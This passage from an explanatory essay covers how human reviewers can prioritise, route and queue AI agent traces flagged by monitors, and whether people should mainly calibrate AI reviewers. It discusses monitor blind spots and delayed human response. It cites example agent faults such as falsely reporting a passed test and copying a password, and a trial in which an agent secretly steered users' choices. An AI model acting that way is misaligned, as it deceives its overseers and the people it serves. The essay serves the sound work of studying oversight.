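| 1.3% or less | 0 |

A team that followed this rule would open about 800 traces and recognise about 71 faults. The rule works only with recalibrated scores.

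Koopman's curve fits a search that sometimes covers the same ground twice. A person usually reads from beginning to end, so the chance of detection rises at a roughly constant rate during the first reading. Stopping after 29 minutes would then have no net benefit, and it would always skip the ending, where nearly half of the decisive errors in the search runs occurred. It is safer to apply the rule between whole readings. A first reading that finds nothing multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.3. The team would then read about 540 traces once and reread the 165 that had an initial fault probability above 7% and no faults found in the first reading. They would find 67 faults, more than under any of the three plans in the first table.

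The curve also treats all faults as equally easy to notice. In practice, the first reading removes the easy ones, so a second reading will find fewer faults than the formula predicts. If the second reader caught only half of what the first missed, the total would fall to about 63.

### Weighting by harm

So far every fault has counted the same. A team that cares more about some faults than others can rank traces by the harm that a reading would be expected to prevent per minute:

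**priority = chance of a fault × harm if missed × hit rate ÷ minutes to read**

Suppose one trace has a 10% chance that the agent falsely reported a passed test, with harm set at 1. Another has a 1% chance that the agent copied a password, with harm set at 50. If the traces are equally long and the hit rate is the same, the second should get five times the priority. If its harm were set at 10, the two would tie. The ranking therefore depends heavily on guessed numbers, and a team should check whether its top 350 would change much under other plausible guesses.

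*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) also considers how much a reviewer can still do about an error. A trace from an agent that is still running may deserve priority over one from an agent whose damage is already done. In a test that allowed review of a fifth of the answers, ranking by this fuller measure reduced exposure to wrong answers about as much as ranking by risk alone. The fuller measure did better on a second metric because it caught different errors, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error people can act on.

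Reading a trace is also of little use if nothing the reviewer could report would change the decision. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) ranked cases by how much a human reader's response was likely to improve the action taken, and tested this ranking with 5% to 50% of cases sent for review. Across 25 pairs of readers and tasks, it produced larger average gains than two trained deferral systems at every percentage tested. Its lead over one of them, a simple decision tree, was much smaller than its lead over the other, and it had no consistent advantage in a control condition designed to leave little for people to improve.

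### Training a model to decide which cases people see

In learned deferral, developers train a model to decide which cases an AI should handle and which should go to people. Routing by confidence, described earlier, uses only the AI's confidence, while learned deferral also uses an estimate of how likely each available person is to be right.

With a limit on everyone's workload, the best reviewer can't take every case. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, proved that the best policy gives each case to whoever has the highest value of

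**expected accuracy on this case − price of that reviewer's time**

The price on the reviewer's time is a shadow price, a number used to allocate the hours rather than money paid to anyone. It rises until the reviewer's assigned work fits the hours available.

For example, suppose a mathematician recognises 80% of faults in proofs and 75% in code, while a programmer recognises 40% and 70%. If each can read half of an evenly mixed queue, the mathematician should read the proofs and the programmer the code. Together they would recognise 75% of the faults, compared with 57.5% if they swapped. The mathematician is better at both, but by 40 percentage points on proofs and only five on code.

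Wu and colleagues tested policies that learn each reviewer's strengths while assigning cases, using pairs of classifiers, language models, and a person with an image classifier. The policies beat random assignment on every dataset and at every division of the work they tried. Assigning 100 cases at a time worked slightly better than assigning them one by one, because the system could compare cases before using up anyone's capacity. However, it delayed the answers. The experiments assumed that the correct answer became known immediately after each decision, which is rarely true of a reasoning trace.

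Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, tested their system in a setting closer to a filter's queue. A model flagged possibly fraudulent bank-account applications, and the system divided the alerts among nine analysts and a classifier, each with a fixed workload. The system reduced misclassification cost by 8.4% on average. In one of the six scenarios, the cost per 100 alerts fell from 4.0 under random assignment to 3.4, where one missed fraud counts as 1.

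The analysts were simulated, so even this modest gain may not carry over to people. In another scenario, the system did no better than random assignment, and its estimates of when each analyst would be right were no better than chance. In a third scenario, the estimates were just as poor but the system still did well, apparently because it correctly identified which alerts the classifier could handle.

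Results also got worse when Alves and colleagues used less training data. The full training set had about 2,900 decisions per analyst, each with a known right answer. Reading that many 85-minute traces would take each reviewer about 4,100 hours, or more than two and a half years at 30 hours a week. The developer would probably have replaced the model under review several times by then. A trace team could more realistically use planted faults to estimate a few broad hit rates, such as each reviewer's rate on code and on mathematics.

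Those estimates can be unfair if they come from ordinary work, because the system may send the hardest cases to the best analyst, who will then appear to perform worse. To avoid this, Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving everyone some randomly chosen cases. Reviewers also tire during the day, and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) adjusts the deferral model for how much work a person has already done.

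Another problem is that nobody checks the cases the AI handles itself. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the AI happens to be right a few times at some level of confidence, the system may stop sending such cases to people, who then never discover that the AI is usually wrong on them. The paper's algorithm avoids this by assuming that the AI is less reliable than the evidence suggests until experts have answered enough cases.

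When a model gave the same answer to a medical exam question all 20 times, it was right only 79% of the time, and a smaller model only 68%. A policy that trusted this agreement without correcting for such errors had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning policy. But the experts in these tests were always right, which made the learning policies' task easier than it would be with reviewers who miss 30% of faults.

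### Why a busy team responds slowly

Flagged traces do not arrive at regular intervals. When none are waiting, a reviewer's free hour is lost, and when several arrive at once, a backlog forms. A team with plenty of spare time soon clears it, but a team that is nearly always busy takes much longer. For one reviewer, if arrivals are random and reading times vary widely around their average, the textbook formula is

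**average wait = average reading time × load ÷ (1 − load)**

Load is the share of working time that reading takes up.

| Load | Average wait before reading starts, in working hours |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 80% | 5.7 |
| 90% | 13 |
| 95% | 27 |
| 99% | 140 |

Raising the load from 90% to 99% gets a tenth more reading done but makes each trace wait 11 times as long. If every trace took exactly 85 minutes to review, the waits would be half as long but would rise just as steeply. Sharing a queue helps a lot, because the average wait for five reviewers at 90% load is only about two hours. If all 2,088 flagged traces joined a queue when reviewers had time for only 700, the load would be almost 300% and the backlog would keep growing.

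A team whose reviewers are always busy therefore uses its hours well but is poorly placed to stop an agent mid-attack. Reviewing urgent traces first solves part of the problem. If they make up a tenth of the work of a reviewer at 90% load, their average wait drops from 13 hours to 85 minutes, while the others wait about 14 hours. Most of those 85 minutes are spent waiting for the reviewer to finish the current trace, so a reviewer who sets it aside immediately can respond in about ten minutes. But the filter has to identify urgent traces accurately. If it marks half the queue as urgent, those traces wait about 2 hours and 20 minutes on average, and the others about 23 hours.

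Even a prompt review may not prevent damage. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes an OpenAI incident in which the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. At Anthropic, people almost always review flagged transcripts within a week, which is fast enough to learn from an incident but may be too slow to limit the harm.

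An incident can also produce a surge of flags. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that 5,000 flags would take years to clear at Anthropic's normal rate of about 50 human reviews a week. They acknowledge that the company could review faster in an emergency, but say it is unclear whether that would be enough in a severe incident.

Online platforms have had this problem for longer. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023 (Lykouris and Weng, 2024, *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*). Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post for review only if the expected loss from leaving it to the AI exceeds the harm from delaying other reviews. They argue that this is better than sending reviewers every post whose score falls between two fixed thresholds, which creates a backlog on busy days and leaves reviewers idle on quiet ones. Saketos and colleagues derive a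 similar rule, which becomes stricter as the backlog grows. The threshold for reviewing traces should therefore rise as the queue grows, and staff should record every change, or they will mistake a stricter threshold for a fall in faults.

When a fault must not get through, the work has to wait for the reviewer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused some high-risk training environments and kept some of them paused until staff could review them by hand. Waiting is safe however long the queue is, but it would delay ordinary work too much.

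### Whether people should mainly calibrate AI reviewers

People already read very little of what AI models write. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and that people read about 50 of those flagged. That means people review at most one transcript in a million. Some argue that people should spend their limited hours reading only enough to measure and correct AI reviewers, which would do the rest. Others argue that people should keep looking for faults themselves, including in traces that every AI reviewer has passed.

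#### The case from cost and speed

At the prices used earlier, having GPT-6 Astra read a 27,000-token trace costs about 27 cents, while having a person read it costs $71. If Anthropic's 100,000 flagged transcripts were that long, reading them all would take about 4,700 people working 30 hours a week. An AI reviewer can also respond before an agent has finished its work.

Human labels are more useful when they help correct many AI verdicts. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having an AI rate everything and people rate a sample, with more human ratings for the kinds of case where the AI's ratings are hard to trust. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) addresses the harder situation where nobody knows beforehand which cases those are.

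Calibration still takes a lot of reading. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that the corrected result is especially uncertain when the AI barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. *The RAT* (2026) started with 200 human-labelled cases and added verdicts from an AI judge with many false positives, but even large numbers of those verdicts could not replace a modest amount of human labelling.

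In the worked case, reviewers recognise 56 faults in 1,000 hours. If another AI reviewer had a recall of 90%, those faults would be enough to measure it to within about eight points, but only for the kind of faults the filter flags. Reading flagged traces therefore both finds faults and helps calibrate the AI, so the two sides disagree less about these traces than it seems. They disagree more about the traces that the AI reviewers pass.

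#### The case from shared blind spots

AI reviewers tend to make correlated mistakes, so adding more of them catches fewer additional problems than it would if their mistakes were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By the design-effect formula from random audits, those ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones. At the same correlation, even 1,000 would be worth fewer than five. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

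Better models may share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as their capabilities grew. Using a different kind of judge doesn't necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested cheaper, faster models built only to make decisions and found that language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one of these models.

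A developer also can't detect shared errors by checking whether AI reviewers agree. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that measuring shared errors normally requires the true answers, which are missing in ordinary use. Reading models' internal states instead of their written verdicts reduced the share of false claims that two models both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. The share fell because the readings were more accurate; their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written verdicts. The true answers have to come from outside the group of similar models, which for now usually means from a person.

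But none of this shows that people would find what the AI reviewers miss. People make some of the same errors as models, though the overlap is smaller than between two models, and they can adopt an AI's mistakes. A trial cited by Pistillo and colleagues found that 86% of the time, participants chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. So a reviewer who reads only an AI's summary of a flagged trace is a poor check on that AI.

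#### What would settle it

Those who want to use human hours mainly to calibrate AI reviewers would need to show that the AI reviewers keep their recall when a new model makes new kinds of mistakes, and that agreement between them is still evidence of a correct judgment on those mistakes. Tests with planted faults that resemble last year's can't show this. A better test would use faults discovered in other ways, such as through a security alert at another company, and count how many the AI reviewers had missed.

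Those who want people to keep searching unflagged traces would need to show that the search is productive. In the worked case, a person reading these traces at random would recognise one fault every 20,000 hours. This would be as productive as reading the last of the 700 flagged traces only if 1.6% of the unflagged traces were faulty, or about 1,600 instead of ten. They would also need to show that people recognise a good share of the faults that AI reviewers miss. A developer could test this by collecting 100 such faults, mixing them with sound traces and giving reviewers 85 minutes per trace.

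Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, has planted failures in real agent runs to test monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo found no published tests of this kind on the people who read what those monitors flag. Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

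On current evidence, AI reviewers should do most of the reading, because no plausible number of people could do it. But AI reviewers may have blind spots, which justifies keeping a small part of the human hours for traces they have passed, read by people who don't know their verdicts. Facebook has made a similar choice for years. *QUEST* (2021) describes how the company has to divide its reviewers' time between labelling posts to train its models and enforcing its rules.
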